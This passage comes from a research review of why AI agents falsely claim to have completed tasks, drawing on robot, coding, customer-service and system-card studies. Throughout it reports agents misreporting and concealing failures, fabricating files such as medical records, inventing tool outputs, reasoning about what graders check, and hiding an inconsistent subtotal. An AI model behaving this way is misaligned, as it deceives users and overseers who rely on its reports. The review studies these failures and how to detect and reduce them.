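However, the tasks differed in more than how visible a failure was. Mistral Small had completed the undisturbed login task all 20 times, so its false claims came from the other three tasks, one of which required it to keep count over as many as ten steps. It may have been worse at counting than at recognising a login page. A better test would vary how visible the same failure is within a single task. Nobody else has repeated the experiment, and the author reports finding five measurement errors in the test software during the study.

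Visible evidence does not always prevent a false report. In 34 of 89 login runs, a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, failed but reported success. In the typical failed run, the agent logged in and then clicked the "Logout" link that appeared. In one such run, the "Login" link reappeared because the agent had logged out, and its final message cited that link as a sign that the login had worked.

Tang and colleagues' study of coding sessions gives some support to the idea that visibility helps. Of the problems that the logs showed were resolved, agents corrected only 3% without an objection from the developer. For malformed commands, wrong paths and similar errors, the figure was 20%. The researchers suggest that agents catch these more often because the command line returns an error at once. Correcting a mistake is different from reporting it, but an agent has to notice the mistake to do either.

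### Which stage each report skipped

The five stages are planned, issued, acknowledged, effect in place and goal met. The table shows what evidence each agent had and which stages it skipped. It includes one more case from Mittal and colleagues, in which a Reddit user describes a support agent that marked tickets as resolved before customers confirmed that their problems were fixed.

| What the agent reported | What it had to go on | Stages skipped |
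|---|---|---|
| Changes pushed to the server | File edits and a look at the local copy | Issued, acknowledged, effect in place |
| Both actions completed, with the second left to another system | One finished action and a note about who would do the other | For the second action: issued, acknowledged, effect in place |
| Pull request "Done" | A successful push to the wrong repository | Effect in place |
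| Search page will show all findings | A changed default in a file | Effect in place |
| Plugin should start normally | A test with a stand-in for the real program | Effect in place |
| New version "deployed and healthy" | A push, and a health result for the old version | Effect in place |
| Support ticket resolved | Its own change to the ticket | Goal met |
| Login successful | A page that offered "Login" again | None, but the agent had undone the effect |

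The search page could also count as a skipped goal, since the edit did change the default. It belongs under "effect in place" because the agent said what the page would show, and that claim sets the postcondition. Llama's failed logins do not fit the sequence. The effect was in place for one step, when a confirming read would have found it, but the agent had logged itself out by the time it wrote its report.

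## Do agents fail to check, or fail to heed what they see?

An airline agent that wrongly reports a refund may never have opened the payment record after sending its request. It may have opened the record and misread it, perhaps mistaking an older refund for the new one. Or it may have seen a record that plainly showed no refund and reported one anyway. A reminder to check helps in the first case but does much less in the other two, where the agent already has the evidence.

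Telling these cases apart takes a record of what the agent had seen by the time it wrote its report.

### Robots with the failure on camera

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) kept such a record in *RUIBench* for two agents that control robot arms, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra). The agents attempted 30 tasks in a physics simulation, such as setting a table, lining up dominoes to topple onto a bell, and seating a graphics card in a motherboard. Most of the study compares 13 interfaces through which a model can command the arm, from setting the angle of each joint to calling a ready-made skill such as "pick".

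Even if the arm reaches the goal, an episode continues until the agent decides it has finished and calls a function to end it, gives up, or runs out of turns or time. A separate program then uses the logged positions of the objects to determine whether the agent reached the goal without breaking the task's rules. The agent never sees this result.

| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
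| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims that a fresh judge recognised from the agent's last images (23 tasks) | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| False claims made without another observation (23 tasks) | 69.7% | 92.1% |

The first three rows fit a total of 390 episodes per agent, one for each combination of task and interface. On that count, Claude Code failed in 117 episodes and claimed success in 96 of them, while Codex failed in 110 and claimed success in 78. Both agents claimed success so often that their claims were weak evidence of it. Claude Code succeeded in 70% of all its episodes and in 74% of those where it claimed success. For Codex, the figures were 72% and 78%.

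To test whether the agents could have known that their claims of success were false, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the task instructions and the last image the agent had received from each camera before claiming success. In a fresh session without the history of the episode, GPT-6 Astra judged from these images whether the task was complete. It recognised most of the false claims as false.

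The researchers also tested the judge on true claims, because a judge that called every episode a failure would catch every false one. It accepted 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's. They had excluded T-shirt folding, which neither agent completed, and six tasks whose results hardly show in a final image, such as playing a tune. The judge's rates therefore apply only to tasks whose outcome a still image can show.

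Most of the false claims also came without another observation, meaning that the agent didn't use its camera tools to look again or zoom in. The agents still had evidence, because the software sends new images from all the cameras after every reply that moves an arm. An agent that places a domino and then claims success has therefore received a picture of the domino.

It is unclear whether the rates in the last row cover all the false claims on the 23 tasks or only those that the judge recognised. Either way, in at least 40% of Claude Code's false claims and 73% of Codex's, the last images showed the failure and the agent claimed success without looking again.

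This supports both explanations, since the agents seldom checked their results at the end of a task and also disregarded images that were clear enough to reveal the failure. An inability to interpret the images is unlikely to explain Codex's false claims, because the same model recognised 81% of them when used as a judge.

The judge had two advantages over the agents. It had no long history of plans and movements to read through, and it was asked directly whether the images showed a completed task. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered. Asking the agent the same question in its own session, just before it ended the episode, would help separate their effects.

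For the remaining 30% of Claude Code's false claims and 19% of Codex's, the judge missed the failure too. Catching those failures might have required a closer look or a different angle.

In two episodes, Codex reported evidence of failure but still claimed success. In one, it wrote that it had placed four upright dominoes in a chain and that "one blue domino fell during handling". It then ended the episode as a success, although a chain with a fallen domino cannot carry the motion to the bell. In a chess task, it noted that the white knight was lying on its side and still claimed success. Codex saw and reported the fallen pieces but failed to compare what it saw with the goal. That comparison concerns the whole task, which is why the researchers' automatic checks on single grasps and placements helped only a little.

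### When nothing marks the failure

Unlike a camera image, a tool's reply can carry a label that marks it as a failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines agents whose tools did not return the value they needed. In 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, the agents asserted a value anyway or invented a reason for withholding one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the response envelope, the part of a reply that carries its status, signalled the failure. Agents that received this signal reported the failure honestly.

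Most of these fabrications are therefore closer to misreading than to disregard. The agent received a reply but had to infer from its content that something had gone wrong. The same could be true of Gemini CLI if the error from its mkdir command never reached the model.

However, agents that see an error do not always report it honestly. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives every model a fixed tool reply that shows a failure, so that failing to check cannot explain a false report, and grades only what the model reports. Some reports still claimed success without support. Unsupported claims were much less common when instructions set out how to report evidence, which suggests that the models could read the failure but did not always use it.

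### Reasoning that argues for success

Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview had the highest rate of false success in Advani's customer-service data. Advani inspected its written reasoning in those false successes and found that the model did not verify the state of the booking or order. It reasoned that the requested action should have worked, then told the customer that it had. "Successfully" and "inform the customer" were among the most distinctive phrases in this reasoning.

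An agent that reasons this way raises the right question but reasons its way to an answer it could have looked up. Advani limits the finding to this model and this benchmark. Qwen's reasoning averaged 1,274 characters in its false successes, compared with 486 for the other models, but Qwen may just write more. Comparing Qwen's false successes with its honest failures would better test whether longer reasoning goes with false claims.

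A model may also settle on its answer before it writes the argument for it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a grid to fetch a key and unlock a door. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model also stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled before that statement.

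If agents form completion claims in the same way, some of the reasoning they give to defend a claim plays no part in producing it. But choosing a step in a grid is very different from reporting a refund, so researchers would need to repeat the forced-choice test on completion claims to find out.

### What agents can answer but do not report

Coding agents can often recall facts that their reports leave out. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed agents through 37 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. Each agent investigated the bug, wrote a fix, tested it and assessed the remaining risks. At four points in this process, the researchers used the session record to write questions about the state of the work, such as which test scripts the agent had written and what each one did. This produced 4,799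 usable questions.

They put the questions to a copy of the agent, split off at that point so that answering could not affect the work. The copies answered 93.6% correctly. A separate model answered 92.7% correctly when it read the full record, but only 52.0% when it read just the user's instructions and the agent's reports. The gap was only slightly smaller at the end of the 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed the fix, where the model answered 92% correctly from the full record and 57% from the reports.

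The 52.0% measures what the reports left out, not how often they were false. A useful report has to leave out a good deal, but not all of these omissions were trivial. Two language models independently labelled a sample of the questions by whether the answer would matter to a supervisor. Among the questions that both labelled relevant, the gap was still 36 percentage points.

In one session, an agent working on the web framework Django found a risk in certain customised sites. If a user changed their password and then visited from another device, the site could return a server error instead of logging them out. The agent's reports did not convey this risk, so a supervisor who read only the reports had no reason to ask about it.

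More often, the report mentioned something too vaguely to be useful. Two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the gap to vague mentions, and smaller shares to complete omissions. One report mentioned a fake test of a database tool but left out that there were two test scripts and that they tested different things.

These results make it less likely that agents omit facts because they have lost access to them. They do not show that an agent was attending to a fact when it wrote its report, because a question directs the model to one part of a long record and a request for a summary does not. In the robot study, too, the failure became apparent when somebody asked a model to look for it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether an agent that falsely claims completion can still correctly answer a question about the same effect, so applying their result to false claims is an inference.

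### What probes of a model's internals detect

Researchers can also look for this information without asking the model anything. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called internal representations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from those numbers.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, trained probes to predict what they call agent completion unfaithfulness. A run is unfaithful if the final report claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required, but the trajectory does not support that conclusion.

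The definition of unfaithfulness covers some reports that would not usually count as false completion claims. For example, an agent is unfaithful if it cannot open the requested file, finds the right answer elsewhere and presents it as coming from that file. An agent that discloses the switch, or honestly reports that it failed, counts as faithful. The researchers treat unfaithfulness as a mismatch between two records, and explicitly not as evidence of intentional deception.

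The dataset contains 3,210 runs from three small open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B-it. Some tasks were solvable, and others were impossible, for instance because the file-reading tool was broken or the document did not exist. Of the runs, 940 were unfaithful, 839 were honest failures and 1,431 were successes. The probe combines the model's representations from the first step, a few steps near the end and the final step into a risk score between 0 and 1.

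The usual measure of such a score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful run scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the model. The best results from language models that read and judged the runs were 0.83 to 0.84.

Part of the probe's score can be explained by whether the task was solvable, so the score alone does not show that the models can detect when they are about to misreport. Every unfaithful run comes from an impossible task, while 63% of the faithful runs come from solvable ones. A probe that could only tell impossible tasks from solvable ones would reach an AUC of about 0.82 on this collection.

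The actual probes did better, so they probably also separate unfaithful reports from honest failures to some extent. That comparison is the relevant one because the agent has failed in both cases and only the report differs. If the test data had the same mix as the whole collection, the AUC for this comparison could be as low as 0.74 to 0.83, depending on the model.

Some of the signal also exists before the agent has called a tool. The representation from this first step reflects the instructions and the task, and leaving it out lowered the AUC for all three models, from 0.92 to 0.87 for Qwen3-14B. This part of the signal may reflect the kind of task on which the model tends to misreport. It cannot be awareness of a failure, because none has happened yet.

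Xu, Song and colleagues also interrupted the agents when the risk score passed 0.5 during a run. The software then prompted the agent to check whether its evidence supported its progress, whether a tool or file had failed, and whether it had switched to a source that it should disclose. A high score at the end triggered a similar check of the final report.

| Model and prompt | Unfaithful runs without correction | Unfaithful runs with correction |
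|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to report limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B-it, told not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B-it, neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B-it, told to report limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% |

The average fall is 40.6 percentage points, which the paper's abstract describes as a reduction of 40.6%. The unfaithful runs came from impossible tasks, so the agents could not have made their reports true by finishing the work. They had to change what they reported, and the evidence they needed was already in their history.

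The main comparisons do not include agents that received the audit in every run, so they do not show how much the probe adds beyond the questions themselves. The table also does not count any true claims that agents withdrew because of an audit.

### Mismatch or concealment

The impossible tasks in this collection come from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which interprets similar behaviour as concealment. The paper defines "agentic upward deception" as an agent meeting an obstacle, concealing its failure, and reporting or acting as if the task had succeeded. It is "upward" because the user is the agent's superior, and often sees only the final report. The paper's formula, that the report appears more successful than the trajectory, is almost the same as the one in *MCAIR*. The word "concealing" adds a claim about the agent that is not in the formula.

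Guo and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2025, on 200 ordinary tasks with a built-in obstacle. When the file-reading tool was broken, the agents answered without reporting the failure in 62.5% of runs on average. When the file opened normally but lacked the necessary information, they did the same in 76.4% of runs. When the user asked for a document that did not exist, the agents fabricated the file in 45.0% of runs.

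The researchers distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model produces unsupported text. They argue that the trajectory often shows the agent recognising the obstacle and then deciding to substitute, simulate or fabricate the evidence. An earlier version of the paper, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), describes ten such runs. In the most serious runs, agents wrote whole documents, including medical records, saved them under the requested names, and then analysed them as if they had downloaded them.

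These runs are strong evidence that an agent can have the facts and report success anyway. An agent that writes a document because it could not find one has noticed, at that step, that the document is missing. But the overall rates don't show this for every run, because they count unreported failures whether or not the agent noticed the obstacle. An agent that reads an irrelevant file may not see that the file doesn't answer the question, and failures went unreported more often in those cases than with the broken tool.

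The 62.5% for a broken tool is hard to reconcile with the finding in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* that agents report a clearly signalled failure honestly. The form of the error may explain some of the difference. Guo and colleagues suggest that their agents received tool errors as ordinary observations, which did not force them to stop.

Other results also complicate the idea that agents generally tend to conceal failures. GPT-5 never hid that a document did not exist, but it failed to report the broken reading tool in 62.5% of runs. In a separate test of three models, requiring a set answer format raised the share of unreported failures from 48–73% to 88–95%. A fixed format may leave an agent no obvious place for a caveat, so the agent could omit one without intending to mislead.

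An explicit instruction to be honest lowered the rate in all three models that received it, for example from 63.8% to 25.0% in one DeepSeek model, so the agents could often report the obstacle when told to. This is equally consistent with agents concealing the obstacle and with agents treating a substitute as an acceptable way to complete the task.

### What would show intent

To show concealment, a study would need evidence that the agent was aware of the failure when it wrote the report, and that it omitted the failure because of what the user would then believe. The method used by Xu, Zhang and colleagues could supply part of this evidence. A researcher could create a copy of the agent just before the final report and ask the copy whether the intended effect had been achieved. If the copy answered "no" while the original reported success, the original had access to the correct answer,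 although it might not have used it when writing the report.

A further test would be to tell the agent, after its last tool call, either that the user will inspect the full trajectory or that the user will see only the report. If agents claimed success more often when told the user would see only the report, even though their copies gave the same answers about the effect in both cases, concealment would become a much better explanation than carelessness.

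A model can contain information it does not use, so probes alone would not be enough. In the grid study by Okcu and colleagues, probes applied before the model began to reason detected with 100% accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open, even in positions the probes had not been trained on. The model still made poor moves, and in three cases it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then chose that direction. Editing the model's internal representations gave the researchers only limited control over its moves.

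Neither *MCAIR* nor the work on upward deception shows intent to deceive, and Xu, Song and colleagues do not claim to show it. Guo and colleagues provide evidence that some agents recognised the obstacle, but their main tests do not vary whether the user could discover it.

A newer benchmark, *AgentDecept* (2026), comes closer by changing the agent's incentives. It tests nine models on 477 scenarios that put an agent under pressure, each paired with a version without the pressure. The reports its judges labelled deceptive include claims of completion after the work failed and accounts that omit known limitations. These reports were concentrated in scenarios with orders from an authority and in those with corrupted tools or files.

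Orders from an authority could lead an agent to hide a failure or to check less carefully, so this pattern does not show which happened. Here too, probes could distinguish the labelled cases, but they missed many when the researchers strictly limited false alarms.

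## Did training on human accounts or on rewards teach agents to claim success?

An agent can have a habit of claiming success without intending to deceive anyone, and it could have learned that habit in either of the two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. The result is called a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

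### What people write down

According to the pretraining explanation, a model reports success because human accounts of an action usually go on to say that it worked. Someone who moves files into a new folder will normally look in the folder afterwards, but in a forum post they will write only "I made a new folder and moved everything into it". People are also more likely to write up a repair that worked than one they abandoned, and most everyday actions do work. If this is how people write, the text a model learns from tends to go straight from describing an action to describing its result.

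The writer of the forum post had seen the folder, but nothing in the post shows this. The model learns to produce the same sentence without making any such observation.

As an invented example, suppose that 95% of written accounts of creating a folder go on to treat the folder as existing, but an agent in a restricted sandbox fails to create it 20% of the time. An agent that followed the written accounts would claim success in 95% of its runs, so at least 15% of runs would end in a false claim. An error message should make false claims less likely, because people who quote an error usually go on to discuss it. False claims should therefore be most common when the tool's reply is empty or ambiguous. This fits the finding in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* that agents honestly reported failures when the tool's reply made them clear. But a failure without a clear error message is also easier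 to miss, whatever text the model learned from.

If agents learned the error from human accounts, base models should make it before any training on rewards. A researcher could give a base model and the assistant built from it the same record of a failed refund, then compare the probability that each assigns to "the refund has gone through". The agents in the studies above had all been through post-training, so their results cannot show whether the error existed earlier. An even better test would be to train two small models on the same accounts, adding the checks that the writers left out to one model's set, and see whether that model makes fewer unsupported claims.

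If agents learned to claim success from human accounts, they should also do so more often after unusual failures than after familiar ones. Programmers often write about failing tests, so a model has seen many reports that admit to them, but few people describe pushing a fix to a pull request that has already merged, as one of the SWE-chat agents did. That example is weak evidence, because unusual failures are often also harder to notice. A fair test would compare failures that are equally easy to notice but that people write about at different rates.

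Written accounts usually present the work as having gone roughly the way the writer meant it to. The explanation therefore also predicts that when an agent departs from its plan, its report will describe the work as closer to the plan than it was.

### Reports that lean towards the plan

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, published in September 2026, measured this tendency in SWE-chat's recorded programming sessions. Its two researchers took the idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued in the 1980s that people use plans as a resource while they act, and afterwards largely reconstruct the appearance of having followed them. Her claim can be tested with numbers on agents because they write down their plans and reports, while the software separately logs what they do.

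For each session, the researchers compared the steps the agent said it would take, the tool calls it made and the claims in its final message. They sorted every item into one of six types, such as reading, writing and executing, so that each record became a sequence of types. A score called divergence then measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

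LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order. Divergence is 0 when the whole plan appears in the log in order, and 1 when none of it does. Another score, the repair index, is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

repair index = (LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)) / length of report

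Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it, and then reads another file instead of running the tests. Two of its three planned steps appear in the log in order, so divergence is 1/3. If it reports that it edited the file and ran the tests, both reported steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so the repair index is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5.

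The agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. In the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median repair index was exactly 0 and the index was positive in 39% of sessions, so the reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the index rose by about 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in divergence, and the correlation between the two was 0.55. Reports did resemble the abandoned plan more than the work when agents had departed furthest from their plans, whereas the median index was negative when agents had followed their plans exactly.

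Part of this rise follows from the definitions. When divergence is 0, the log contains the whole plan in order, so anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, and the repair index cannot be above 0. Even reports written without regard to the plan would score 0 or less in those sessions, but could score above or below 0 in others. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records, which barely changed the result, but this does not remove the constraint. The definitions do not force the index above 0 when divergence is high, so the positive scores there are better evidence that reports lean toward the plan. Recalculating the index after swapping reports between sessions would show how much of the rise comes from the definitions.

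The scores are also too coarse to detect many false completion claims. "Executing" covers any command, so the index can count a claim to have run tests as matching a log that contains only text searches. The researchers found such errors by reading logs themselves. One agent reported "Created PR #117" after running eleven commands that inspected an automated build and reading some configuration files. It had not run any command that creates a pull request.

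A report can be biased towards what the agent planned and still be right about the result. If an agent finds a better way to fix a bug but reports the fix it had planned, the program works, but the user is misinformed about how the agent fixed it. Departures from the plan were often harmless, since they did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code.

The reports' lean towards the plan fits the pretraining explanation, but it would also fit others. The agent has the plan in front of it when it writes the report, and the plan is much shorter than a log with a median of 59 actions, so a model could rely on it merely as a convenient summary. The plan also tends to restate the user's request, so a grader that compares the report with the request would favour a report that matches the plan. The researchers mention two possible causes, training towards coherent narratives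 and summaries that anchor on the plan, and say they cannot distinguish between them with their data.

### What a grader pays for

The reward explanation is that post-training can teach agents to claim success. If a grader gives credit for a confident claim without checking the actual result, the agent is rewarded for claiming success and gets nothing extra for verifying it. The agent does not have to work this out, because the training software strengthens whatever behavior scored well.

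An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what the grader looks at. An agent sends a refund request that takes effect in 80% of runs. If it checks the payment record and finds no refund, it sends a second request, which works half the time. Checking therefore raises the share of runs with a refund from 80% to 90%, and in this example it has no downside.

The table shows the average score per run under three graders. The first reads only the report and gives 1 point for a claim of success and 0 for an admission of failure. The second checks only the payment record and gives 1 point if the refund is there. The third compares the report with the payment record and gives 1 point for a true claim of success, 0.2 for an honest admission of failure, and 0 for a false claim.

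| What the agent does | Grader reads only the report | Grader reads only the payment record | Grader compares the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims success without checking | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Checks, retries if needed, then claims success whatever it found | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Checks, retries if needed, then reports what it found | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

With the grader that reads only the report, the honest agent scores lowest and checking doesn't raise the score. A grader that inspects only the payment record rewards the agent for checking and retrying, but it gives the same score to an agent that admits a failure and one that hides it. Training with this grader leaves the wording of reports unchanged, so a habit from pretraining could persist through a great deal of reinforcement learning on real outcomes. Only the grader that compares the report with the record rewards honesty,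 and in this example honesty adds just 0.02 to the score per run, because failures that persist after a retry are rare.

Graders may also inspect the state in only some runs. Suppose the agent knows that there is no refund. Admitting this earns 0.2, while a false claim earns 1 if nobody inspects the state and 0 if somebody does. If the chance of an inspection is q, a false claim earns 1 − q on average, which is more than 0.2 whenever q is below 80%. If graders also deduct a point for each false claim they catch, the average falls to 1 − 2q, and honesty earns more once q is above 40%. A developer who can't inspect most runs can therefore compensate with a penalty.

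Models have learned to exploit graders in roughly this way. Yang and colleagues point to Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predicted replies, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. They also cite the assistant in a project called SALMON, which began describing its own answers as helpful or perfect. Its developers responded by adding a principle against the assistant judging its own performance. Neither model was reporting on completed work, however.

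Persuasive wording alone does not always fool a judge. Yang and colleagues also cite tests by Zheng and colleagues on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers. A fixed, persuasive reply with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, although replies structured to exploit the judge did better. An agent's false claim of completion usually follows some real work in the same run, so a judge may find it more believable than a claim with no work behind it.

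Learning from examples could produce the same habit without any grader. If a developer collects runs for a model to imitate and discards the ones that failed, the agent truthfully reports success at the end of every remaining run. The model never sees an example in which the agent finds that the refund is missing and reports it. It can learn to end a run by reporting success without learning that the report depends on the payment record. If so, adding runs in which the agent fails and admits it should lower the rate of false claims, even if the graders stay the same.

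### Reasoning about graders during training

Developers can look for evidence of the reward explanation in what a model writes during training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's safety tests, gives examples from an early training snapshot. In one task, the model had to add a promotion to a business's social media schedule. It wondered "what if the grader checks" for a signature in the post and listed what the grader would probably look for, though nobody had mentioned grading. In another task, a user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, and did not ask the user about it.

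Anthropic calls these cases concerning because they imply that the model at that stage cared more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding. Grading only an agent's reports would encourage that priority. But Anthropic saw no clear instances of such overt reasoning in the finished model, which also made fewer misleading claims about task success than earlier models. A model can therefore reason about graders during training without ending up more prone to false claims.

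Anthropic used a language model to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes of Claude Opus 5. The clearest worrying pattern was that Opus 5 gave confident final answers that its own reasoning did not support. Most cases involved mathematics. In one puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube, Opus 5 wrote "I'll go with B" in its reasoning after deciding that B was the typical answer to such puzzles. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonal lines consistent at the shared edges, as if it had worked through the folds.

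The same review found behaviour closer to false completion claims. The model sometimes invented the output of programs it had not run, or blamed a visible defect on its environment and declared the task finished anyway. It wrote "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust." before submitting one program without running it.

A grader that checks only for the letter B would give a lucky guess full credit and ignore the invented analysis. Reward is therefore a plausible cause of the cube answer, but this example alone does not prove it. Records showing which of these episodes earned a reward, and whether the invented explanations became more common during training, would be stronger evidence.

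While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found a case where the model's reasoning shows that it shaped its report to fit an expected answer. On a multiple-choice accounting question, Opus 5 calculated 3,300, which was not among the options. It guessed which option was intended and picked 3,600. It then noticed that a subtotal would expose the inconsistency and decided to leave the subtotal out. Anthropic found cases at least this serious in less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The question came from an evaluation, where an answer has to match one of the options, so the case is weak evidence of how the model reports a refund.

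The best evidence that the effects of a mistaken reward can spread to new settings comes from a different behaviour, guessing login details. While training Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discovered that some of the simulated computers used for practice were accidentally rewarding the model for such guesses. The model then showed related behaviour in environments outside its training. Anthropic audited all its computer-use environments and removed the affected ones from later training runs. If rewarding password guesses can affect a model's behaviour in new settings, rewarding unsupported claims probably can too, but this case doesn't show how often that has happened.

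### Rewarding a model for confessing

OpenAI has tested the reverse of this mechanism by rewarding a model for admitting its faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession", a separate account of how well it followed its instructions and whether it cut corners. The model first answers the user. Then, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, it receives a further prompt to list the requirements its answer was supposed to meet, analyse how well it met them, and say what it was uncertain about.

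The grader scores the confession only for honesty, regardless of the quality of the answer. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* adds that OpenAI did this in 25% of the training, when the model performed the task and reported on itself but did not learn from its task score. In the refund example, the agent would get the same reward for saying "there is no refund on the record" as for saying "the refund is on the record", provided that the statement is true, so admitting the failure would not lower its reward.

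OpenAI sorts the results by whether the answer followed the instructions and whether the confession claimed that it did. It reports that confessions were very likely to be accurate, and that most errors came from honest confusion rather than an attempt to mislead.

The experiment supports part of the reward explanation, since it shows that a developer can make a model's self-reports more candid by changing the rewards. But it does not show that earlier rewards caused the overclaiming, because a new reward could correct a habit from pretraining just as well.

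The method also does not change the original answer. A customer who is falsely told "your refund has been processed" will not learn of the error from the confession unless someone passes it on. The confession is also limited to what the model can know. An agent that never opened the payment record can admit that it did not check, but it cannot say whether the refund appears in it.

Models may also disclose less when they have been told the behaviour is wrong. Anthropic gave Claude models problems whose answers were easy to find in files they were not supposed to use. When a follow-up message asked whether they had seen leaked information, the models admitted it in the vast majority of cases. But when the instructions described using such information as "cheating", every model became less likely to mention it in its final explanation. Both explanations predict this, because a grader would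 probably mark down an admission of cheating, and people who cheat rarely mention it in their own accounts.

### Have newer models become more honest?

If training produced the habit, different training should be able to reduce it, and the test results Anthropic publishes with its models show large changes from one model to the next. The most relevant test uses the record of a coding session with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or a requested feature that is missing. The testers present the record to the model as its own work and ask for a summary, sometimes with encouragement such as "Looks like you did a great job!" They then count how often the model doesn't mention the problems.

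Claude Opus 4.8 failed to mention them in 3.7% of cases, according to Anthropic, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, although the difference between its own figures is more than sevenfold. The later Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than all the other Claude models in the comparison. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog that summarised the Mythos 5 card, gives 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, the less restricted model released alongside it, and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with Anthropic's statement that previous models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time.

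These percentages do not describe ordinary work, because Anthropic deliberately chose records from earlier training runs in which the model being trained had misled the user in its final summary. This makes the test harder. The records also confirm that models produced misleading summaries during training, but not that those summaries earned high scores.

A model can also fail the test without falsely claiming completion, by not mentioning a problem such as a design decision that the agent made without approval. The model does not have to check anything, since the signs of failure are already in the record. A good score therefore means that a model reports the failures it has been shown, but an agent with a perfect score could still announce a refund without opening the payment record.

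The models may differ in pretraining text, graders and general ability, so the scores cannot show which of these caused the difference. The scores do make it unlikely that learning from human writing sets the rate permanently.

In another test, Anthropic asks a model to run code, read a file or query a database without giving it a tool for doing so. An honest model would reply that it has no such tool. In 5% of cases, Opus 4.8 gave the user the false impression that it had run one. The later Mythos 5 did so in 13%, close to Mythos Preview's 15%. Anthropic connects this with a more general shift in Mythos 5 towards attempting an answer rather than declining. This shift led it to answer more factual questions correctly, but also to invent more when it lacked what it needed. A grader that gives credit for correct answers and none for declining would push a model in this direction, although Anthropic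 does not say that this happened.

For Opus 5, Anthropic introduced a measure of false completion claims, which include calling a task verified when it is not. A language model scores about 3,200 simulated investigations per model. Opus 5 misled users about as often as recent models or less often, and was much better at disclosing its own bad or lazy behaviour. Anthropic says its successor in these tests, Mythos 5.1, falsely claims completion less often than previous models. However, Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to say something it knows is false when the harm seems low.

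Results from longer and less controlled work are less encouraging. Opus 5 often overclaimed in the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues. People who tried Opus 5 before its release complained to Anthropic that it made confident, unsupported claims, sometimes based on invented data, and later retracted them. Anthropic had warned in its card for Opus 4.8 that its diligence tests are short and simple, and are worse at predicting behavior in the long sessions where such failures are most likely.

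Those tests also largely leave out agents that supervise other agents. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the Opus 5 card with the company's internal records, and Mythos 5 noted in the review that Opus 5 could pass on its helpers' claims to the user without verifying them. The false claim may then start with a helper, and the supervising agent repeats it without having seen the action or its effect.

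## Do cost and step limits make agents skip the confirming read?

When an agent makes a confirming read, the company that runs it pays for the extra call and the text the model processes, and the customer waits longer for an answer. An agent could skip the read just to keep its runs short, even if its training never rewarded confident claims. Skipping it is sometimes the right decision, so a test of this explanation needs a standard for when a read is worth making.

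### When a read is worth its cost

Suppose an agent has requested a refund and received an acknowledgement. Whether it should now open the payment record depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that the refund is missing despite the acknowledgement.
- d is the chance that the read reveals a missing refund.
- L is the loss from a missing refund that goes unnoticed, over and above the loss from one that the agent notices and then repairs or reports.
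- c is the cost of the read.

The read prevents the loss only if the refund is missing and the record shows that it is, which happens with probability p × d. Checking therefore pays when

p × d × L > c

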